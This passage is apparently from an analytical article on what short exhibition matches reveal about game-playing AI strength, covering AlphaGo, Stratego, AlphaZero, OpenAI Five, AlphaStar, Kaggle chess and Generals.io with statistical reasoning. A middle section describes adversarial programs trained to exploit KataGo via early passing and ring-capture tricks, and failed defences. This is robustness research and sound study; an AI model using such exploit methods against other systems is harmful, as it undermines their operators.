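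The percentages also depend on who is playing. AlphaGo's came largely from games against itself, so a 70% estimate was not a forecast of how often it would beat Lee from that position. Regan found that the curve converting a chess engine's evaluations into expected scores has to be about 60% steeper for players rated around 2600 than for players rated around 1600. On that scaling, if the stronger players score 75% from a position, the weaker players would score about 67%.

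### What the experts saw

Professionals could judge the moves as well as the score. They knew Lee's play from hundreds of games, so only AlphaGo's level was new to them, and they could follow how he lost each game. After the third game, a professional quoted by Hassabis said that AlphaGo had "played almost perfectly". A 3–0 score between equals has a one-sided p-value of 12.5%, but an expert who also sees the champion outplayed in all three games has good reason to rule out equality sooner than the score alone would justify. Such verdicts are less reliable because the experts already knew who had won.

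Experts' record before the match was poor. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. An expert quoted in the British Go Association's *Major Step Forward in Artificial Intelligence* judged from the game records that AlphaGo seemed stronger than Fan, "but I couldn't tell by how much", and doubted that it could face the world's best. That may have been a fair assessment of the October version, which DeepMind kept improving until March. Or it may have been too low, because when a program isn't designed to increase its lead, its games against a weaker opponent give little sign of how much stronger it is.

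Experts also misread individual moves. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game against Lee was so odd that the professional commentator Michael Redmond thought someone had relayed it wrongly. Regan at first took it for a beginner's move. Lee took more than 15 minutes to reply, and the move became the most admired of the match. When AlphaGo later played online as Master, it invaded corners unusually early. *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (The World of Chinese, 2017) reports that players thought the program had lost its mind, until it had won all 60 games.

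Kasparov mistook an error by Deep Blue for insight. Near the end of the first game of their 1997 rematch, Deep Blue was losing and made a rook move with no apparent purpose. Kasparov and his team concluded that the machine had calculated far enough ahead to find that the natural alternative also lost. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had kept the program from selecting a move, so it had picked a legal one at random. In the next game, Kasparov resigned in a position that analysts later found he could have drawn.

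Silver believes that the strange move helped unsettle Kasparov. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* estimates that Kasparov played about 200 rating points below his usual form against Deep Blue, which fits that account. But the error range for the 1997 match extends up to 2845, so he may have played at his normal level of 2820. A baffling move is evidence of deep calculation only if deep calculation produces such moves more often than faults do. In 1997, Kasparov had no stronger program to check the move with.

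## Whether a result carries over to other opponents and conditions

A match samples games between two players under one set of rules. Playing more games measures each player's chance of winning more precisely, but gives no direct information about other opponents. The five games in Seoul could not establish how AlphaGo would do against a player whose style differed from Lee Sedol's, or with five minutes on each clock instead of two hours.

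### More games or more opponents

Suppose a program wins 70% of its games against leading players on average. Some styles suit it better than others, so its win probability varies from player to player with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An organiser who wants to estimate the 70% has to deal with two kinds of luck, in the choice of opponents and in the games themselves. If the organiser picks opponents at random,

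standard error = √(0.01/opponents + 0.20/games)

The 0.01 is the square of the 10-point spread between players. A single game has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and subtracting the 0.01 leaves the 0.20.

| Opponents | Games against each | Total games | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 5.5 |
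| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 |

If the spread between opponents is 10 points, 20 games against 20 different people are as informative about the group as 1,000 games against one of them, because the error with a single opponent never falls below 10 points, however long the match. That spread is an assumption, and a match against one person can't reveal the true figure.

Organisers of public matches usually invite one champion instead of a random group of players. That makes sense if strength is a single quantity. How well that assumption holds depends on the game and on what the opponents are trying to do.

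### Twenty games of Stratego

Pim Niemeijer has won four world championships in Stratego and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of its rankings. He played the program Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks, which left him time to rest and prepare between games. Sokota and colleagues paid him $1,000 to take part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. They told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so any weakness he found would still be there in the next game. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four.

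Sokota and colleagues leave the draws out of their p-value. If each of the other 16 games had been a coin toss, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 would have been 17 in 65,536, or 0.026%. This calculation treats the games as independent, but Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that they were not. The true figure could be higher or lower, depending on how the games were related.

Winning gets harder for the program as the human learns. If the two had started level and only Niemeijer had improved, a score of 15–1 would have been even less likely than calculated. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered the arrangement a large handicap for Ataraxos.

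Learning makes the average score harder to interpret. Suppose Ataraxos's expected score was 95% in the first ten games and 75% in the last ten. The overall average of 85% would describe neither half, and 75% would be the better forecast for a 21st game. Under the Elo formula, a score of 85% corresponds to a lead of 301 points and a score of 75% to a lead of 191.

In some matches, the machine's side has had the advantage in preparation. In 1997 IBM's team could adjust Deep Blue between games, while Kasparov had no recent games by the machine to study.

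Fatigue and poor form affect several games at once, which makes lopsided scores more common even between equals. As an extreme case, suppose Niemeijer was equally likely to be in good or bad form for the whole series, and Ataraxos had a 30% chance of winning each decisive game if the form was good and a 70% chance if it was bad. The two sides would be equal on average, but Ataraxos would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games 1.3% of the time, about 50 times as often as if each game were a coin toss. That is still rare, so the conclusion that Ataraxos was stronger than Niemeijer still holds. The games were also spread over three weeks, so one bad spell was less likely to affect them all.

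A shared influence also limits how much a longer match can add. In Parshakov's formula, the effective number of trials cannot exceed one divided by the correlation between them. At the correlation Parshakov found in Counter-Strike, 20 games count as 8.3 independent ones, and an endless series would count as only 13.5. When the shared influence is fatigue, it also favours the machine, which doesn't tire.

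In August 2025 Ataraxos played another 40 games, against people attending the Stratego world championship, and won 38 of them. The exact 95% confidence interval for its win probability is 83% to 99%. It scored higher than it had against Niemeijer, presumably because these opponents were weaker on average and had less time to study it. These games tested Ataraxos against a range of styles, while the earlier series tested how much one champion could learn about it in three weeks. A group of experts who shared their discoveries for several months might learn more.

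Sokota and colleagues tested their program against more opponents in Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side instead of 40. It played four series of 50 games against three of the four top-ranked players and won all four series. The p-value for the combined record is below 0.0013%, with the same caveats. This calculation treats the 200 games as the sample, which is reasonable for a claim about these three opponents, but for a claim about top players in general the sample is closer to three people.

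### A weak player that beats KataGo

Niemeijer had 20 games to look for a weakness. A computer can search for one over far more games, and it doesn't need to be good at the game in any other respect.

KataGo is the strongest freely available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, called *adversaries*, solely to beat it. Each adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could look up how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but had no access to the network's internal numbers. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. The training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

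The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against early passing and repeated the attack. The new adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring.

The ring attack works even when KataGo searches deeply. Researchers measure search in *visits*, the number of steps the program takes through possible continuations before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, but the adversary beat the patched version at that setting in 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%). Against the unpatched version, the adversary won 72% of games even when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

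The adversary plays poor Go and loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned the ring attack from it and can use it to consistently beat KataGo and other top programs without a computer's help.

Ordinary games against strong players did little to reveal this weakness. An older program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and KataGo is stronger than ELF OpenGo. If ordinary opponents trigger a fatal weakness once in 1,000 games on average, a 20-game match has only a 2% chance of exposing it. Even a 1,000-game series will miss it more than a third of the time.

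A system's *average-case* strength is its expected score against the opponents it usually meets, and its *worst-case* strength is its expected score against the opponent best able to exploit it. A match against a champion is some evidence of average-case strength, but it gives only an upper limit on worst-case strength, because another opponent might do better. At 4,096 visits, the patched KataGo would win nearly every ordinary game against a human, but its worst-case score is at most about 4%. KataGo is superhuman on average but not stronger than every human, because some people know the ring attack.

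### Attempts to repair it

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had been using since December 2022, starts a small share of the program's training games from positions that occur in the ring attack. Later versions stopped losing to the original adversary. But after more training against these versions, the adversary learned other forms of the ring that worked. A different adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, using an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no benefit.

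For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat almost every earlier adversary almost every time. They then trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo, and it won 81% of games against it at 512 visits.

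For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different design, in case the old design had caused the weakness. Ring attacks also beat the new program. They suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. A program whose only opponent is equally strong and plays the same way may not explore enough to find the positions it misjudges.

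The table gives the adversaries' win rates against different versions of KataGo, all at superhuman amounts of search.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
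| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |

The rows involve different adversaries and different amounts of search, so they do not form a trend, but they suggest that the defences made the attack less reliable. Even so, a 42% win rate is surprisingly high for an adversary whose basic trick is easy to explain to a beginner.

These results also suggest that a good score against a known opponent provides limited reassurance about new ones. KataGo's score against the original adversary rose from near zero to 100%, but training a new opponent showed that the weakness had not been fully repaired. Niemeijer's failure to beat Ataraxos more than once likewise doesn't show how well an opponent trained specifically against Ataraxos would do.

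### When no rating fits

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. This pattern is called *intransitivity*, and it means the three can't be ranked on a single scale of strength.

A simpler case shows how an Elo rating fails. Three players, A, B and C, have these win probabilities:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 75% | 25% |
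| B | 25% | – | 75% |
| C | 75% | 25% | – |

A score of 75% corresponds to a lead of 191 points, so A should be rated 191 points above B, and B 191 points above C. That puts A 382 points above C and predicts that A will win 90% of their games, but A wins 25%.

If each pair plays equally often, the ratings that best fit all three pairs are equal. They predict a 50% chance of winning for each player in every game, which is wrong by 25 percentage points. More games would only make this error clearer.

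The schedule can also make one player look better than the others. If A scores 75% against B and 25% against C, it will score 70% overall when nine in ten of its games are against B, but 30% when nine in ten are against C. A table of results for each pair avoids this problem. Events like Kaggle's match every model against every other, so they can provide more information than the single ranking they publish.

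The adversary's win rate against KataGo is a very poor predictor of its results against amateurs. It beats KataGo in 97% of games, which puts it about 600 Elo points above KataGo. If KataGo is rated 1,000 points above an amateur, the adversary should be 1,600 points above that amateur and lose about one game in 10,000, but it actually loses most of their games.

Researchers disagree about how often intransitivity matters among strong players. Wang and colleagues present their results as a counterexample to a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and others that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. If that argument is right, intransitivity should be rare in comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo. But the adversary is not a skilled Go player, so the argument may still hold among players who are all trying to play well. Ratings would then be a reasonable guide to ordinary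 competition, but a poor one when someone trains specifically to beat one opponent.

As the three Stockfish settings showed, Elo gaps may not add up even when the players' ranking is clear. In Stratego, one reason is that strong players choose many moves at random to stay unpredictable. Sokota and colleagues note that this can make the margin between two players smaller than their results against a third player would predict, and they call Elo "useful but flawed" for the game.

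### AlphaZero against Stockfish

The conditions of a match can change the size of a gap even when the opponents stay the same. In December 2017, DeepMind published a preprint on AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that had learned chess by playing against itself. In 100 games against Stockfish 8, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

Chess programmers and players objected to the conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, pointed out that both programs had to spend exactly one minute on each move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into how the program chooses when to spend more time on a move, and the fixed time made that work useless. Romstad also thought Stockfish had too little memory for storing positions it had already analysed, and noted that the version was a year old. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that Stockfish had no *opening book*,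 a stored collection of good opening moves.

The hardware was harder to make fair. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips for neural networks, and Stockfish ran on ordinary processors, which can't run AlphaZero's network efficiently. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 80,000. An organiser could give the two sides hardware of equal cost, power consumption or arithmetic speed, and each choice would produce a different match.

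DeepMind answered most of these objections a year later in a paper in *Science*. AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish 8 with a normal time limit, and Stockfish had 32 times as much memory as before. The ranges in the table use the earlier formula for matches with draws.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 1 minute per move | 3 hours, plus 15 seconds per move |
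| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins–draws–losses | 28–72–0 | 155–839–6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Estimated gap | +100 | +52 |
| Approximate 95% range | +68 to +134 | +44 to +60 |

AlphaZero was still clearly stronger, so the conditions of the first match don't explain its win. But its estimated lead was about half as large, and the ranges for the two estimates don't overlap, so luck is unlikely to explain the drop. The longer time limits probably account for some of it, because strong programs draw more often when they have more time, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%. Stockfish may also have benefited from more memory and control over its own thinking time. Because the two matches differed in several ways at once, we can't tell how much each change contributed.

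DeepMind also varied the conditions. AlphaZero won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book. It also beat Stockfish with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which partly addresses the complaint about hardware.

Varying the opening positions mattered too. Two programs that always start from the same position may repeat similar lines, so 100 games can contain much less variety than one might expect. For the preprint, DeepMind had also played 100 games from each of 12 popular human openings. AlphaZero won 290 of these 1,200 games, drew 886 and lost 24. The losses show that AlphaZero was beatable from positions it had not chosen.

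The extra matches support the claim that AlphaZero was stronger than the Stockfish of 2017 and early 2018 across a range of reasonable conditions, but the size of its lead depends on the time limit, the hardware and the openings.

### The proposed match between Grok 5 and T1

On 25 November 2025 Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, the next model from his company xAI, play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. League of Legends, like Dota 2, is a video game for two teams of five. The South Korean team T1 had just won its third world championship in a row. Its official account replied, "We are ready, R U?" (Wildenhoff, 2025, *Elon Musk wants Grok 5 to play against the "best human team"*).

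GameRevolution quotes Musk's proposal that Grok see the monitor only through a camera, with eyesight no sharper than normal human vision, and have "reaction latency and click rate no faster than human". VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* adds that Grok would have no direct access to the game's code or data.

Without the camera rule, a program can receive the exact position and health of every visible character at once. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both read this data instead of a picture of the screen. A human player sees only part of the map at a time and has to decide where to look, so attention is a large part of the skill.

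The speed limit matters because a program that reacts instantly can dodge attacks that no person could avoid. It might then win most fights with mediocre tactics, and the score would be weak evidence that it could plan or coordinate better than T1. With both limits in place, a win would be much better evidence of strategic skill. A loss would be harder to interpret, because Grok might read the screen too slowly even if its plans were good.

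As worded, the limits leave several ways for a program to gain an advantage:

- "No faster than human" could refer to an average person or to the fastest professional. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) takes it to mean average human capabilities, which would put Grok at a disadvantage against T1.
- A cap on the average click rate would still allow superhuman bursts. At 300 clicks a minute, a program could make 20 clicks in one second of a fight and then rest for three seconds.
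- Neither limit covers accuracy. A program that clicks no faster than a person but never misses its target still has an inhuman advantage.
- One model controlling all five characters would coordinate them perfectly, whereas T1's players have to talk to one another.

The organisers would also have to decide how many games to play and whether T1 could practise against Grok beforehand. Practice would matter a lot if Grok had a weakness like KataGo's. Musk said that Grok 5 could learn any game by reading the instructions and experimenting, so a fair test of that claim would need a record of how much Grok 5 had trained on League of Legends.

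The match has not taken place. Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, responded to Musk with "let's discuss", but Grok 5 is late. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that xAI had planned to release the model in the first quarter of 2026 and had still not released it in early December. On 10 November Musk suggested it might need another two or three months, which would push the release into 2027.

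## Exhibitions checked against longer tests

Grok 5 has yet to play a team in public, but OpenAI tested its own five-player system, OpenAI Five, in an exhibition match and in a longer public trial. After the system beat OG, the public played 7,257 competitive games against it in just over three days. AlphaStar and the models in Kaggle's chess exhibition also went on to longer tests. A newer program for the online game Generals.io had no exhibition match but spent two months on a public ladder, a ranking system that pairs players for rated games.

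### OpenAI Five's short matches

OpenAI Five played eight games against strong teams in August 2018. The first three were a public best-of-three match against five players in the top 0.05%, four of them former professionals. OpenAI (2018) reports that the program won the first two games. For the third, the audience deliberately chose a bad combination of heroes (Dota 2's characters) for the program, and the humans won.

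At the start of each game, the program used the hero line-ups to estimate its chance of winning. The estimates were 95%, 76% and 2.9%, and the first and last are about 1,100 Elo points apart. They came from a network that had learned mostly by playing itself, so they aren't precise forecasts of games against people. But they suggest that the choice of heroes can matter more than any plausible difference in skill between two professional teams.

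Four days later, OpenAI Five lost 1–2 to Team Secret in private. At The International later that month, with line-ups chosen by a third party, it lost one game to paiN Gaming, one of the world's top 18 teams, and one to a group of Chinese stars. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI Five kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. The exact 95% confidence interval for the win rate after an 0–2 score runs from 0% to 84%, so the better side could have lost both games. The month's total of three wins and five losses isn't decisive either.

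The program then won every game that Berner and colleagues list against professional teams:

| Date | Opponent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| April 2019 | OG | 2–0 |

After the OG match, OpenAI described the three earlier contests as 2–0 wins. The longer list also includes games with unusual set-ups, such as both teams using the same heroes. The program won those too, so OpenAI's description left out no losses.

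Twelve straight wins put the win probability above 78% by the method used for shutouts, compared with above 22% for the OG match alone. The 78% bound applies to the average across four teams, and to a program that OpenAI was still training between matches.

OpenAI attributed the improvement since The International to eight times as much training compute, and reported that the April version beat the August one in 99.9% of games, which corresponds to a lead of 1,200 points. The August version was at a disadvantage in those games because it had trained on an older edition of Dota 2. It had won three of eight games against strong human teams, so if the full lead carried over to human opponents, the April version would lose to such teams about once in 600 games. The public, most of whom were much weaker, beat it once in 173. Eight games are too few to place the August version precisely, but the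 public's higher win rate suggests that much of the lead did not carry over to games against people.

### 7,257 games against the public

The public games, which OpenAI called Arena, ran from 18 to 21 April 2019. OpenAI Five won 7,215 games (99.4%) and lost 42. It faced 3,193 teams, and 29 of them beat it at least once.

Of those wins, 3,140 were games that people abandoned, which OpenAI counted as wins for the program. People often quit when they were losing, some of them as soon as both sides had chosen their heroes. Without the abandoned games, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* mixes the two counts, giving 4,075 wins alongside the 99.4% rate for the full total. On the Elo scale, the full record corresponds to a lead of 894 points and the finished games to a lead of 795. The fair figure is probably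 closer to 894, since most people who quit were on their way to losing.

A two-game match could hardly have revealed a loss rate this low. At 0.6% per game, the chance of at least one loss in two games is

1 − 0.994² ≈ 1.2%

To have a 95% chance of seeing a loss, an organiser needs n games, where

0.994ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 500

The first human win came late, in the 459th game, more than six hours after Arena opened. At a constant loss rate, a wait that long would happen about 7% of the time, which is a weak sign that players got better. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that the Dota community had worked together to catalogue the program's weaknesses.

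The losses were also unevenly spread. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten times. Arena was open for 78 hours, so at half an hour per game, a team playing nonstop could have finished at most 156 games. Unless it quit many games early, that team won at least 6% of its games, about 11 times the average, and probably much more.

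The average team played only 2.3 games. Arena tested the program against many opponents, but for most of them the test was as short as the OG match. The team with ten wins shows that a program can beat the public 99.4% of the time and still be much more vulnerable to a few opponents who have worked out how to play against it.

### Two forecasts

After the OG match and before Arena, Alex Irpan, a machine learning blogger, expected somebody to find a "cheese" strategy, an odd plan that works because the opponent cannot handle it. Visitors to an earlier event had found several that beat OpenAI's one-against-one program after it had defeated professionals. Irpan mentioned AlphaGo Master's 60–0 record as a precedent for a program that was too good to beat, but pointed out that far more than 60 people would try to beat OpenAI Five.

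He was right that the number of challengers would matter, and the team with ten wins may have found some kind of exploit. But Brockman said nobody had discovered one that was easy to carry out. The winners were also very good players. GamesBeat puts their average matchmaking rating at 6,500, while OpenAI places a rating of about 5,000 at the 95th percentile. A weakness like KataGo's, which amateurs can learn to exploit, would have produced more wins by ordinary players. However, three days of human effort is a much less thorough search than the one that found KataGo's weakness.

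The other forecast came from N0tail, a member of OG. In an interview after the match, he said that his team would take at least one game out of five "for sure" and would win very reliably by the end of 50. If "for sure" means a 95% chance, OG needed a 45% chance of winning each game. A team with that chance loses two games in a row 30% of the time, so the 2–0 score is only weak evidence against N0tail's claim.

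Arena didn't settle the question either, because few of the 3,193 teams were close to OG's level. OpenAI retired the program from competition instead of playing the 50 games. OG also may not have been the strongest opponent available. Irpan noted that the ranking site GosuGamers had the team in 11th place at the time.

All of these results come from a reduced game. The program could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed four items that let a player control several units at once. With so few heroes, the program could evaluate every combination when choosing them. Irpan counts about 9.8 million combinations for 17 heroes, whereas the full set has tens of quadrillions. OpenAI also trained the program with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, but with the larger selection it reached only about the 95th percentile of players before the OG match. Neither the 2–0 win nor the 7,257 public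 games can show how the program would have done with all 117 heroes.

### AlphaStar on the ladder

AlphaStar's ten wins over TLO and MaNa look much stronger than two wins over OG. DeepMind (2019) said in January that the match against MaNa took place under professional conditions with no restrictions on the game. But AlphaStar played only as Protoss, one of StarCraft II's three races. It could also observe everything visible on the map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera.

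In the live game that January, MaNa beat a DeepMind prototype that had to move the camera itself. Smithsonian Magazine describes the loss, in front of tens of thousands of viewers, as a blow to the company.

The camera may have made the difference, as many people concluded, but a single game is poor evidence for this. The ten earlier wins are compatible with a win probability as low as 74%, and a program with that probability would lose about one game in four. The prototype was also a different version of AlphaStar, so the camera wasn't the only change.

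The longer test began later in 2019 on Battle.net, the game's official server. According to DeepMind (2019), AlphaStar played on the same maps and under the same conditions as human players, and reached Grandmaster level with all three races. It ranked above 99.8% of active players. According to *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster*, the conditions in January had been more favourable to the program.

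AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players on the ladder. The Register (2019) puts the European region at about 90,000 players, so up to about 180 people there could have been as good as AlphaStar or better. The 10–0 exhibition score was not enough to show that it was stronger than all humans.

The ladder record was also short. The first version, trained only to imitate human games, played 90 games. A second, partly trained version played 180. The final version started from the second one's rating and played 90. If it divided these equally between the races, each race's rating included only 30 of the final version's games. Thirty games between equal players give a margin of error of about ±125 Elo points. Starting from a weaker version's rating may also have held the final ratings down, because a ladder rating takes time to reflect an improvement.

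Vice reports that DeepMind used anonymous accounts. That stopped opponents from preparing for AlphaStar or trying tricks that work only against computers, which makes the rating a fairer measure of ordinary playing strength. But it also made the ladder a poor test of how easily people could exploit the program. In Arena, by contrast, everybody knew what they were playing, and many came to look for weaknesses to exploit.

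### Kaggle's chess knockout and its leaderboard

Eight language models played in the August 2025 chess exhibition. Organisers seeded them using preliminary test matches, according to *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (Chess.com). Each match had up to four games. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* says the first model to reach 2½ points would advance, but several matches ended 4–0, so the organisers evidently let play continue after a match was decided.

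OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches by that score, against Kimi K2, o4-mini and Grok 4, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. Grok 4 had looked like the favourite for much of the event, but it repeatedly lost its queen in the final. BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* quotes a Chess.com writer who thought that, until the semi-finals, nothing seemed able to stop Grok 4.

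Kaggle's full leaderboard came out after the exhibition. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives estimated human ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. The gap of 291 points predicts an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−291/400)) ≈ 84%

With an expected score of 0.84 per game, o3 would sweep a four-game match about 50% of the time (0.84⁴) if no game could end in a draw. Draws add to the expected score but prevent a sweep, so the true chance was at most about 50%. The stronger model won the final, but the sweep made it look more dominant than it was.

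The 4–0 score was also weak evidence of the size of the gap. A model with a 100-point rating lead could sweep four games up to 17% of the time, and one with a 600-point lead up to 88%, so a sweep is unsurprising across most of that range. The score also couldn't show how well either model played by human standards. Both were far below the master level of about 2200, and Chessdom notes that the leading tournament for chess engines requires an estimated rating of at least 3000.

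### How many games per pair?

Published accounts disagree about how many games each pair of models played for the August 2025 leaderboard. Before the event, Google promised over a hundred. Afterwards, Chessdom quoted Kaggle as saying "40+ matches per pairing". *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (2025), a blog post by tontuftechies, specifies 40, with each model playing White in 20. The best estimate is 40 or slightly more, because Google's figure was only a plan, while Kaggle was describing what had happened.

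At a score of 84%, 40 games between two models give a margin of error of about ±150 points, and 100 games give ±95. The leaderboard's margin should be smaller because it combined the results of all the pairs. But Google described the exhibition games as a sample of the matches, so the ranking may include them and not be a fully independent check.

The tontuftechies post also gives ratings for other models, but needs care. It puts o3 at 2500, which it calls grandmaster level, and then states that current models are far below expert humans. Its figure for Grok 4 is within two points of Chessdom's, so the error seems to be confined to o3. If its other ratings are right, they allow a check on two more results:

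| Match | Result | Rating gap | Expected points out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 against Grok 4 (final) | 4–0 | 291 | 3.4 |
| o3 against o4-mini (semi-final) | 4–0 | 577 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro against o4-mini (third place) | 3½–½ | 234 | 3.2 |

The third-place score comes from *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final, Wins Kaggle's AI Chess Exhibition*. In all three matches, the stronger model won and exceeded the score its rating predicted, but by less than one point out of four.

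The knockout also put the top four models in the same order as the leaderboard, partly through luck. Grok 4 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in the other semi-final with a rating lead of only 52 points. Assuming no draws and one extra game to settle a tied match, a model with that lead wins a four-game match 64% of the time, so Gemini could easily have reached the final instead. Seeding also helped the two orders match, because it used earlier results to keep strong models apart in the early rounds.

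In February 2026, Kelly reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings on the leaderboard. Newer models had overtaken o3, the exhibition's winner, in six months. Unlike an old match score, a rating list can be updated to reflect that change.

### Two months of Generals.io

In Generals.io, two players spread their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Each can see only the squares next to their own territory. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors. The agent then played on the public ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026 without being changed. It ran on two accounts to collect games faster.

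The agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. It also played long series against the two highest-rated humans, whose records Straka and colleagues extended to September. The table gives some of these results as Elo gaps, with errors estimated by the approximate formula.

| Opponents | Wins–losses | Win rate | Estimated gap | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rated games | 946–201 | 82% | +269 | +245 to +295 |
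| Humans rated below 80 | 306–40 | 88% | +353 | +295 to +410 |
| Humans rated 100 or more | 110–48 | 70% | +144 | +85 to +205 |
| Mithraaaa | 189–67 | 74% | +180 | +130 to +230 |
| shimatetsu | 32–18 | 64% | +100 | 0 to +200 |

The overall win rate mostly reflects which opponents the ladder supplied. Against the best humans the agent is still ahead, but by much less.

Straka and colleagues report that the community regards Mithraaaa as the best player of all time. The agent wins 74% of its games against Mithraaaa. At that rate, it would win a best-of-five match 88% of the time, and the human would win about one in eight. If they played all five games regardless of the score, the agent would win all five 22% of the time. An audience might reasonably take a 5–0 score for total domination, although the agent loses more than a quarter of its games against this player.

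Even 50 games were barely enough to show that the agent is stronger than shimatetsu. The one-sided p-value is 3.2%, but a two-sided test gives about 6.5%, which is not significant at the 5% level. The result also depends on when the record ends. The agent led 25–17 during the two-month window, for a one-sided p-value of 14%, and then won seven of the next eight games, which brought the p-value below 5%. The evidence that the agent is stronger than Mithraaaa does not depend on these choices, because the agent already led 184–65 when the window closed.

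The agent finished first in all ten weekly rankings that overlapped the test, but Straka and colleagues warn that these are one continuous record rather than ten separate victories. The site also publishes a conservative rating, which subtracts three times the uncertainty from a player's estimated strength. This rating rises with the number of games played even if the player's skill stays the same, and the agent had played far more games than any of its closest rivals.

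To check the ranking, Straka and colleagues recalculated everyone's ratings from all 173,776 ranked games that people and programs played in those two months. They tried three values of Elo's K factor. A smaller K makes a rating reflect a longer stretch of games.

| K | Games a rating mainly reflects | Agent's lead | Chance that another player rates as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 154 | 0.3% |
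| 20 | 20 | 137 | 6% |
| 40 | 10 | 156 | 25% |

The agent's lead is about the same in every row, but confidence that it ranks first falls sharply as the ratings depend on fewer games. With more than 14,000 players on the ladder, somebody is nearly always on a winning streak, and a streak looks the same as real strength in a rating that mainly reflects ten games.

Under a second rating system, OpenSkill, the agent had a 98% to 99% chance of being stronger than every one of the 571 players with at least 100 games. That figure depends on the assumption that a player's rating stays equally reliable when they stop playing. When Straka and colleagues let the uncertainty grow during breaks, the agent still ranked first, but the chance that it was stronger than all of those players fell to between 65% and 72%.

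Its results against the two leading humans are better evidence that it was hard to exploit. Mithraaaa had more than 250 games to look for a weakness in a program that never changed, and could study public replays between them. After the window closed, the agent still won 12 of its 15 games against the two players. Researchers trained a computer opponent to beat KataGo, but nobody has reported doing the same with this agent, so its worst-case strength remains unknown.

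### Direction, size and robustness

The table compares each short match with the longer or later evidence. Direction means which side was stronger, size means by how much, and robustness means whether the result held for other opponents, conditions and versions.

| Short match | Direction | Size | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five lost 0–2 at The International | Probably right for that version, which also lost 1–2 to Team Secret | Unknown, since two losses fit anything from a slight edge to a hopeless deficit | Poor: a later version won 12 games in a row against professionals |
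| OpenAI Five beat OG 2–0 | Probably right, given ten other wins over professionals | Unknown against OG; the 99.4% score came against much weaker teams | Mixed: it held against most of the public, but one team won ten games, and nobody tested all 117 heroes |
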